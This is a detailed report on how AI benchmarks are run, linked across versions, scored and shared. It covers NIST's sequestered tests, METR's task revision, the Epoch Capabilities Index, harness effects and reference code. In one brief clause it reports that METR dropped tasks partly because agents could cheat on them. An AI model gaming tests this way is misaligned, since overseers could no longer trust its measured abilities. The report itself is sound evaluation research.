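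2. NIST publishes a test plan with the version of the data, the types of input and output, and the metric.
3. A model provider signs a participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's interface.
4. NIST puts the model in a queue and tests it when there is capacity, first come, first served.
5. NIST publishes the model's name, its scores and their uncertainty, and updates its general analysis at least once a year.
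6. As models improve, NIST adds harder tasks.

The first three tests use images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 trials on spotting public safety events. Testing was due to begin in August. The programme started with results from a single example model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

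NIST intends to post results for every submitted system and name the organisation that submitted it. This would prevent the selective publication that caused problems on Chatbot Arena. Data providers also benefit. For example, a hospital could find out how well the leading models perform on its scans without publishing the scans or building its own test system.

Secrecy has drawbacks, however. Outsiders can't check the answer key for errors, so they have to trust NIST to find them. The data also stay secret only if the model runs where the data are kept, because a developer that received the items on its own servers could have a copy after the first run. The queue could become a problem for a standard that requires retesting after every update, because a vendor that updates its system six times a year might have to wait for a test each time.

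Sequestration also doesn't prevent saturation, which is why the harder tasks matter. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that with so few tasks, a model's results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. AITE has no pass marks. A regulator could borrow the method, but it would need its own data and limit.

### Linking two versions of a test

Suppose a fraud screen scores 80 per cent on version 1 of a test and, with no changes to the screen, 50 per cent on version 2. Version 2 must be harder, though luck may explain part of the difference. If the pass mark is 75 per cent on both versions, the same screen passes the first and fails the second. To keep the requirement equally strict, the standards body has to work out which score on version 2 corresponds to 75 per cent on version 1.

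Version 2 divides the odds of a correct answer by four. At 80 per cent, the screen gets four items right for each one it gets wrong, so dividing by four leaves one right for each one wrong, or 50 per cent. A score of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1, which become 0.75 to 1, or 43 per cent. This is a better rule than subtracting 30 points from every score or multiplying every score by 5/8, both of which would also turn 80 into 50.

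| Score on version 1 | Subtract 30 points | Multiply by 5/8 | Divide the odds by 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 45% | 47% | 43% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 56% | 69% |
| 95% | 65% | 59% | 83% |

The rules roughly agree near the score of the system that links the versions, but they diverge for stronger systems. One rerun can't show which rule is right. If the standards body also reruns an older system that scored 95 per cent on version 1, a score of about 83 per cent on version 2 would support the odds rule. The odds rule is exact only if the items within each version are about equally hard. When their difficulty varies, item response theory provides a fuller method.

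Linking the two versions through a single system is also imprecise. With 500 separate items in each version, the 95 per cent interval for the factor of four runs from about 3.0 to 5.3, so the equivalent of the old pass mark could be anywhere from 36 to 50 per cent. Rerunning ten older systems should narrow this range considerably, unless they all fail the same items.

The other way to link versions is to keep some items in both. If version 2 has 500 items, including 100 from version 1 that are typical of it, the unchanged screen should still get about 80 of those 100 right. Its other 170 correct answers must then come from the 400 new items, which is 42.5 per cent of them. If its score on the shared items dropped to 60 per cent, the likely cause would be a change in the harness or the settings, and the body should find that change before comparing the versions.

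Shared items have a particular weakness in AI, because developers have had more time to train on them than on new items. If two new systems both get 45 per cent of the new items right, but one gets 80 per cent of the shared items and the other 99, the second may have been trained on the shared items. Linking the two versions through the second system's scores would make version 2 look harder than it is. Rerunning older systems avoids this problem if they predate the items and somebody can still run them.

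### How METR changed its tasks

METR had to deal with most of these problems when it revised its tasks in January. The original set, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could cheat. That left 228 tasks, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

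METR reran only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some of the oldest would have needed large changes to the software that lets them use tools. Some estimates rose and others fell.

| Model | Time horizon, old tasks | Time horizon, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
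| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR switched to different testing software at the same time, which could have made the results impossible to interpret. So it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the change of tasks mattered more overall.

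The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days means a 21-fold increase, while 131 days means a 48-fold increase. METR had good reasons to change its tasks, but the change more than doubled the growth a reader would project from its chart. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

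METR calculated the trend since 2019 by combining its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and got the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. This assumes that a minute is comparable across the two versions, which the GPT-4 results give some reason to doubt. If the horizons of the three oldest models would also have fallen on the new tasks, the true trend is steeper than the combined one.

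METR's method depends on using human completion time as a common scale of difficulty, which lets it add new tasks without shared items. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this scale on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

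The human times are uncertain too. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a 24-hour limit, which is what a legal threshold would depend on.

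### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, which also runs FrontierMath, connects 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index without needing human completion times. Its *Overview* explains that the index connects them through models that took more than one. If one model has results on an old benchmark and a newer one, and a second model has results on the newer one and the latest, the index can connect all three, even though no model took every test.

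Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability.

The computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. These values have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes two points on the scale, as Celsius does with the freezing and boiling points of water. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

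On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 would score 27 per cent and one at 140 would score 50 per cent, while models at 170 and 180 would score 95 and 98 per cent. The benchmark is saturated for the stronger pair, so the index needs harder benchmarks to separate them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that the method assumes no relationship between performance and either task length or training compute. The method does assume that one number can describe a model's general capability. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and not much better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The method also treats each benchmark's difficulty as fixed, so if newer models have trained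 on an old benchmark's items, the index will count some of the resulting score gain as greater capability.

Equal steps on the scale don't necessarily mean equal improvements either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The index can still show broad progress across many saturated benchmarks, but it would be a poor basis for a pass mark because a model's score can change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks, even if the model hasn't.

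### Can the requirement stay the same?

A requirement can outlast the test used to check it if it describes something outside that test. A limit of "at most 1 per cent of honest claimants flagged" will still mean the same in 2030, even if the agency draws a new sample of claims every year and changes the software that counts the flags. The four-fifths rule kept its ratio for decades while employers replaced the hiring tests it applied to. By contrast, a requirement to score 80 per cent on a named benchmark has no meaning once the benchmark is gone.

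The EU's AI Act leaves even more open. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", as quoted by El Filali and Bedar. Parliament won't have to amend that phrase when new benchmarks appear, but, like the Act's rule on accuracy, it specifies no test.

A standard can do better by putting the requirement in its main text and the current test in an annex with a shorter review cycle. Whoever edits the annex can then make the requirement stricter or more lenient without changing the main text. In the 80-and-50 example, leaving the pass mark at 75 would make the requirement much stricter, and lowering it to 30 would make it more lenient. The editor should therefore have to publish the reruns and the calculation that link each new pass mark to the old one.

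Linking fails when the new test measures a different ability. Some of METR's November tasks require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A limit set for coding tasks with checkable answers couldn't be converted into a limit for tasks that require judgement, because a model's results on one kind of task don't predict its results on the other well.

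A fixed requirement also fails when the system gains new ways to do harm. Suppose the agency replaces its fraud screen with an agent that can freeze payments and write to claimants' employers. The agent might flag only 0.8 per cent of honest claimants, well within the limit, but each mistake would leave someone without a month's rent or a job. The agency would need a new requirement, perhaps on how often the agent freezes a payment without a caseworker's approval, and it couldn't derive one from the old test results.

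## Open reference implementations

Suppose the agency rules that its new agent may freeze at most one payment in 1,000 without a caseworker's approval. Two laboratories test the agent on the same claims. One counts a freeze as unapproved if a caseworker approved it ten minutes later, and the other doesn't, so they report different rates even though both followed the rule as written.

A reference implementation is published code that carries out a standard and that other people can use to check their own versions. Anyone can read it to see, for example, whether a late approval counts. Programmers have to settle such questions before the code will run, even if the committee that approved the text didn't notice them.

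| What the text might say | What the code has to settle |
| --- | --- |
| Ask each question | The exact wording of the prompt, and whether worked examples come first |
| Record the answer | Which part of the reply counts, and what to do if it contains two answers |
| Allow one attempt | Whether a server error uses up the attempt |
| Allow ten minutes | Whether the clock runs while the system waits for a tool |
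| Allow web search | Which search engine, and which sites to block because they carry the answers |

A much longer text could answer all of these questions, but each laboratory would still have to turn it into code and could make mistakes.

### The internet's two-implementation rule

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, asks for working code before it promotes a specification. Its 1996 rules required at least two independent implementations that worked with each other before a specification could move past the first level. A 2011 revision cut the number of levels from three to two but kept that requirement.

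The rule tests the document as well as the code. If two teams work only from the text and their programs can't communicate, either one team made a mistake or the text is incomplete. A single reference implementation is a weaker test, because its programmers may have helped write the text and can fill a gap without noticing it.

Evaluation code needs this check more than email software does. When two email programs interpret a standard differently, they fail to exchange messages and users complain. Evaluation harnesses that disagree in this way still produce plausible percentages, so nobody notices until someone runs both on the same replies.

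### Strict and lenient scoring

Suppose a standard requires a chatbot to get at least 65 per cent on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The chatbot answers 700 correctly, but 60 of those answers are in an unexpected format, such as "the second option" instead of "B". A strict scorer counts 640 correct answers (64 per cent), so the chatbot fails, while a lenient scorer counts all 700 (70 per cent), so it passes.

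The choice of scorer can also change which of two products ranks higher. If a rival gets 670 answers right, 10 of them in an unexpected format, it scores 66 per cent with the strict scorer and 67 with the lenient one. It therefore beats the first product under strict scoring but loses to it under lenient scoring.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a real reversal of this kind on MMLU. Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B when a pattern-matching program looked for the answers, but lost when people or another language model judged them.

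How often pattern matching fails depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, pattern matching failed on 1.3 per cent of replies from the largest Gemma 3 model and 47.4 per cent of those from a small Llama 3 model. The language of the answer can also matter. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program for extracting answers to maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would come out as 1.

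The effect also varies by task. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), models had to pull evidence from research papers. On one group of open-ended tasks, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly included material, was 20.7 with strict matching and 71.3 with lenient matching. On one task that required a single final answer, the score was 39.0 either way.

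The strict scorer is sometimes the better one. If another program has to read the chatbot's letter and act on it, "the second option" is useless, and 64 per cent is the right score. A very lenient scorer might also give a mark for "It's either B or C". The standard has to specify which skill it covers, and the code should come with sample replies and the correct mark for each. With 200 such samples, a laboratory could check its own scorer in a few minutes.

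### Three versions of MMLU

The best-known harness dispute began in 2023, when users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower MMLU score on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, investigated. Its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations of MMLU.

The implementations differed mainly in how they obtained the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a tester can either compare those probabilities or have the model write a reply.

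| Code | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, from the benchmark's creators | Whichever of the letters A to D is most probable | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM, from Stanford University | The text that the model writes, which must be the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version | Whichever full answer, letter and text together, is most probable | 48.8% | 52.7% |

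LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 6 to 8 points with the first two methods and trailed it by 4 with the third. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then changed its code to match the original method. None of the three methods is clearly correct. The original, for instance, helps weak models because it ignores any probability they give to nonsensical replies.

### How much the harness matters now

Newer models are less sensitive to such details on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* looks at four code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions. Each library has its own prompt, and the default temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, ranges from 0 to 1 across the libraries. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but repeated runs with the same code varied about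 as much.

An agent's harness, often called a scaffold, supplies the tools, handles errors and controls how much of the earlier work the model still sees. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, with a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

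Studies from autumn 2026 found much smaller effects on average. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two harnesses, and found that the choice of model mattered about five times as much as the choice of harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, no harness moved the average by more than 0.7 points, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness led on average across seven models, and that changing the harness mostly had the same effect as rerunning the test.

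But averages can hide large effects on individual products. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the harness with the largest deficit on one model had the largest lead on another, and opposite effects cancel out in an average. In *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5's score varied by 5.3 points between harnesses. A pass mark applies to one product at a time, so a vendor whose product scores 5 points lower with the laboratory's harness can fail even if the average effect is zero.

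Some of the reported gaps may be luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* says that one run of 445 tasks on a single model can't reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 points, so anyone who reports a harness effect should also report a rerun with nothing changed. The 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is probably too big to be luck alone.

The same harness code can give different scores if the model runs on different software or a different company's servers. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five software packages for running models and finds that their effect on scores depends strongly on the model. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned empty replies or cut replies off early. It also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between two ways of connecting to its model.

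Model rankings seem to vary less between implementations than scores do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own code with HELM, using different prompts and a different temperature. Where the scores differed, the order of the models was often the same. Shared code is therefore most valuable when a standard has a pass mark, since a buyer who only wants the best of three products can tolerate a harness that lowers each one's score by 4 points.

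### The main projects

People use the word "reference" for several kinds of code. Some projects provide a general framework for writing tests, others contain specific tests ready to run, and a few publish code mainly so that people can check their own code against it.

| Project | What it fixes | Who maintains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | The structure of a test, its limits and its logs | The UK AI Security Institute, with outside contributors |
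| LM Evaluation Harness | The prompt and scoring method for each benchmark it contains | EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory, with outside contributors |
| Evaluation Reference Stack | A recommended set of tools for running tests | The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations |
| MLPerf reference code | The model, data and target quality for tests of computing speed | MLCommons |
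| PanEval | A platform for running many benchmarks on large models | The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects |

UK AISI's *Inspect* explains that a test in the framework has three parts. The dataset contains the questions and the right answers or grading guidance. The solver gets a reply from the model, perhaps by letting it reason step by step and then criticise its own work. The scorer marks the result. A tester can therefore adapt the solver to a particular model without changing the scorer, a separation that the international guidance on comparability recommends.

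Inspect has been open source since May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, reports more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its evaluation platform on it. Epoch AI also uses it to run its own tests.

Inspect leaves the prompt and the scoring rule to whoever writes the test. Its companion, Inspect Evals, fixes them for more than 200 existing benchmarks. To check a new version of a benchmark, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, 2025) run a leading model on part of it and investigate any result that differs from the published one by more than 5 per cent. Differences are fairly common, because the original researchers often didn't publish their exact settings.

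To save money, contributors may test only a tenth or a fifth of the items, or spend at most $100, so the check is rough. If a model's true score is 80 per cent and a contributor tests it on 100 questions from a very large benchmark, a correct copy will be more than 5 points off about one time in six. A scorer that wrongly takes 4 points off every model could also easily pass.

The AI Alliance's *The Evaluation Reference Stack* aims for a "de-facto standard" platform for companies whose developers aren't evaluation experts. The stack runs tests that two companion projects define, so it doesn't determine what to measure. The components in the AI Alliance's *Evaluation Platform Reference Stack* include EleutherAI's harness and IBM's Unitxt, a library that lets people describe a test without supplying code for others to run. The platform was still under development at the time.

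MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware can train or run AI models, is the closest to a reference implementation in the strict sense. For each test, MLCommons publishes code that defines the task but isn't tuned for speed. A chip maker rewrites the code for its own hardware and, in the "closed" division, must keep the model equivalent to the reference. In many of the tests of running models, the rewritten version must reach at least 99 per cent of the reference accuracy, or 79.2 per cent if the reference scores 80. Companies also review each other's submissions, and have good reason to look closely because a rival's unfair shortcut could cost them sales.

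PanEval grew out of FlagEval, a framework from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval*, the framework has an independent codebase so that European developers can adapt it to their own languages and rules, and no single organisation controls it. The foundation presents it as a way to support compliance with the EU's AI Act. However, a good result on PanEval doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of compliance, which comes only from following a harmonised standard.

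Agent benchmarks pose a practical problem for all such projects because each agent may need its own connection to each benchmark. With 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, that is 1,760 connections. Shi and colleagues instead connect each benchmark and each agent to a common format, which takes 102 connections. They check each converted benchmark by running the same agent and model on the original and converted versions.

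### Shared formats for results

Evaluators can keep using different harnesses if they all use the same format to record what they did. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for results and a public database, which by May covered about 22,000 models and 2,300 benchmarks. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the model's reply to each item. Programs automatically convert results from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into this format.

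One of their examples is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Researchers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error on the text and N is the number of words in some code and the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) in other code. The same run of Llama-2-7B gives 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token. Someone who compared a compressed model's per-word perplexity with the original's per-token perplexity would think that compression had badly damaged the model, even if it had changed nothing.

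Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks. On one, the official run and the rerun followed the same recipe but used different examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records contained empty replies with scores of zero, while the rerun produced real replies. So a standard has to fix the versions of both the code and its supporting software, and require evaluators to keep the replies. The database can save some of this effort. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the database's results at up to $370,000, not counting the more expensive tests of agents and reasoning models.

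Evaluation Cards display these results together with information about each benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used the system to examine about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and found large gaps:

- For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The limit on the length of replies was missing from 95.6 per cent and the temperature from 93.9 per cent.
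- The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation that the cards call for.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of them.

When developers and third parties reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6 per cent for third parties.

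Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database didn't draw on. The 5 per cent cut-off also doesn't account for chance, which can make two honestly reported scores differ by that much on a test as short as GPQA-Diamond. But even if half the gaps could be explained in these ways, most published scores would still be hard to reproduce.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website shows missing fields next to the completed ones and never estimates a missing score. This puts some pressure on developers to fill in the blanks but doesn't oblige them to. A regulator could go further by rejecting results with blank fields.

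### When everyone shares the same bug

Shared code makes results comparable, but it also spreads mistakes to everyone who uses it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 harnesses and classified 16,560 issues that users had raised. Scoring errors made up only 8.3 per cent, but they are hard to notice because the harness still produces a believable number. Faults in widely shared code have included these:

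- EleutherAI's harness relied on a fixed list of "unknown" answers for BBQ, a test of social bias. On a version of the data with different answers, it misclassified more than 8,000 of them.
- The same harness gave Llama 3.1 8B almost perfect marks on every summarisation task in a benchmark called LongBench.
- A user reported in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* that a fault in how the harness split text into tokens had cost LLaMA-based models about 5 points on average.
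- The code for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ended a model's reply at the first colon. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says this unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models. A model that began with "Here is my working:" would have lost the rest of its answer.

A user found the LongBench bug by comparing the harness's output with published results. If those results had come from the same code, they would have contained the same bug. Abbas and colleagues worry about this kind of monoculture in their own repository, and Zhao and colleagues advise developers to compare the results of independent versions of a scorer before each release.

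Comparing averages isn't enough, though. Shi and colleagues had reviewers check every conversion in three stages, yet their later audit found four tasks that no agent could pass because the converted code never triggered the events that scoring depended on. Four failures barely change an average over hundreds of tasks, so testers need to compare results item by item.

### Who controls the code and who pays for it

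When contributors changed how EleutherAI's harness scored MMLU, they also changed the ranking on another organisation's leaderboard. The change was an improvement, but if a legal pass mark had depended on that harness, a few programmers could have moved a product from fail to pass without notice or any right of appeal.

Maintainers also decide what to include. Abbas and colleagues favour benchmarks that other researchers cite and that come from major laboratories or academic groups. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for an unknown group to get its test adopted. At Every Eval Ever, the core maintainers have the final say in disputes. But they can't quietly remove an awkward result, because accepted records are permanent and conflicting ones, such as LLaMA's two MMLU scores, are kept side by side.

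Anyone who disagrees with the maintainers of open code can copy it and develop it separately, as the Eclipse Foundation did with FlagEval. This limits the maintainers' power, but a vendor gains little from its own copy if the regulator accepts only the original. A standard should therefore name an exact version of the code, and the standards body should decide when to adopt a newer one.

A harness also needs constant maintenance. Zhao and colleagues found that 41.4 per cent of the issues arose where a harness connects to outside models, datasets and AI judges, all of which can change without warning. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. The UK AI Security Institute paid for the development and upkeep of Inspect Evals in its early months, and a charity funded the coordination of volunteers,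 who worked in five-week groups. Hugging Face has archived the Open LLM Leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models. A company can stop such a project whenever it likes, but a regulator whose pass mark depends on the code can't, so the regulator ought to help pay for it.

### Open code with closed data

The remaining objection is that an open test leaks into training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how easy this is to exploit. The researchers trained small, older models on public test sets and compared them with the best systems on HELM's leaderboard. The small models could score well on tests such as MedQA, a set of medical questions, without any meaningful ability to answer new questions.

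The usual reply is to publish the code and keep the test items secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) makes a careful case for this kind of selective disclosure. It recommends that evaluators be open by default and publish the scoring code, any AI judge's instructions, the settings and the uncertainty in their results. They should withhold dangerous material, attack methods and enough of the test items to limit contamination. In place of dangerous items, they should explain how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps publish artificial examples.

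This would work fairly well for a fraud screen. The agency could publish its harness with 200 invented claims, so that a vendor could check before the official test whether the harness misreads its system's output. The agency would keep the claims used in the official test private.

The BBQ bug shows a weakness in this reply. That code worked on the data its programmers had in mind and failed on data with different answers. If the real items are secret and the published examples differ from them in some small way, outsiders can run the code many times without finding the fault. The body that holds the data should therefore run a second, independent scorer on the secret items and publish how often the two scorers disagree. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 responses, the two scores can differ by at most 3 percentage points, and someone can read those 300 responses. This still won't catch an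 error that both scorers share.

Feedback to developers can also leak test items. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need to know exactly where their system failed. But a vendor that sees 50 new failed claims after each of six tests a year will have seen 300 by the end of the year, or 15 per cent of a 2,000-claim test. The agency could instead describe the kinds of mistake, or retire every claim it reveals.

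Some test code has to stay partly closed. An automated test of a chatbot's safeguards, for example, may contain working attacks. An AI judge may also have to stay secret, like AILuminate's jury, and outsiders then can't check it directly. The evaluator can still publish how often the judge agrees with people on a fresh sample of replies, separately for each kind of mistake, and let an independent laboratory repeat the comparison under a confidentiality agreement.
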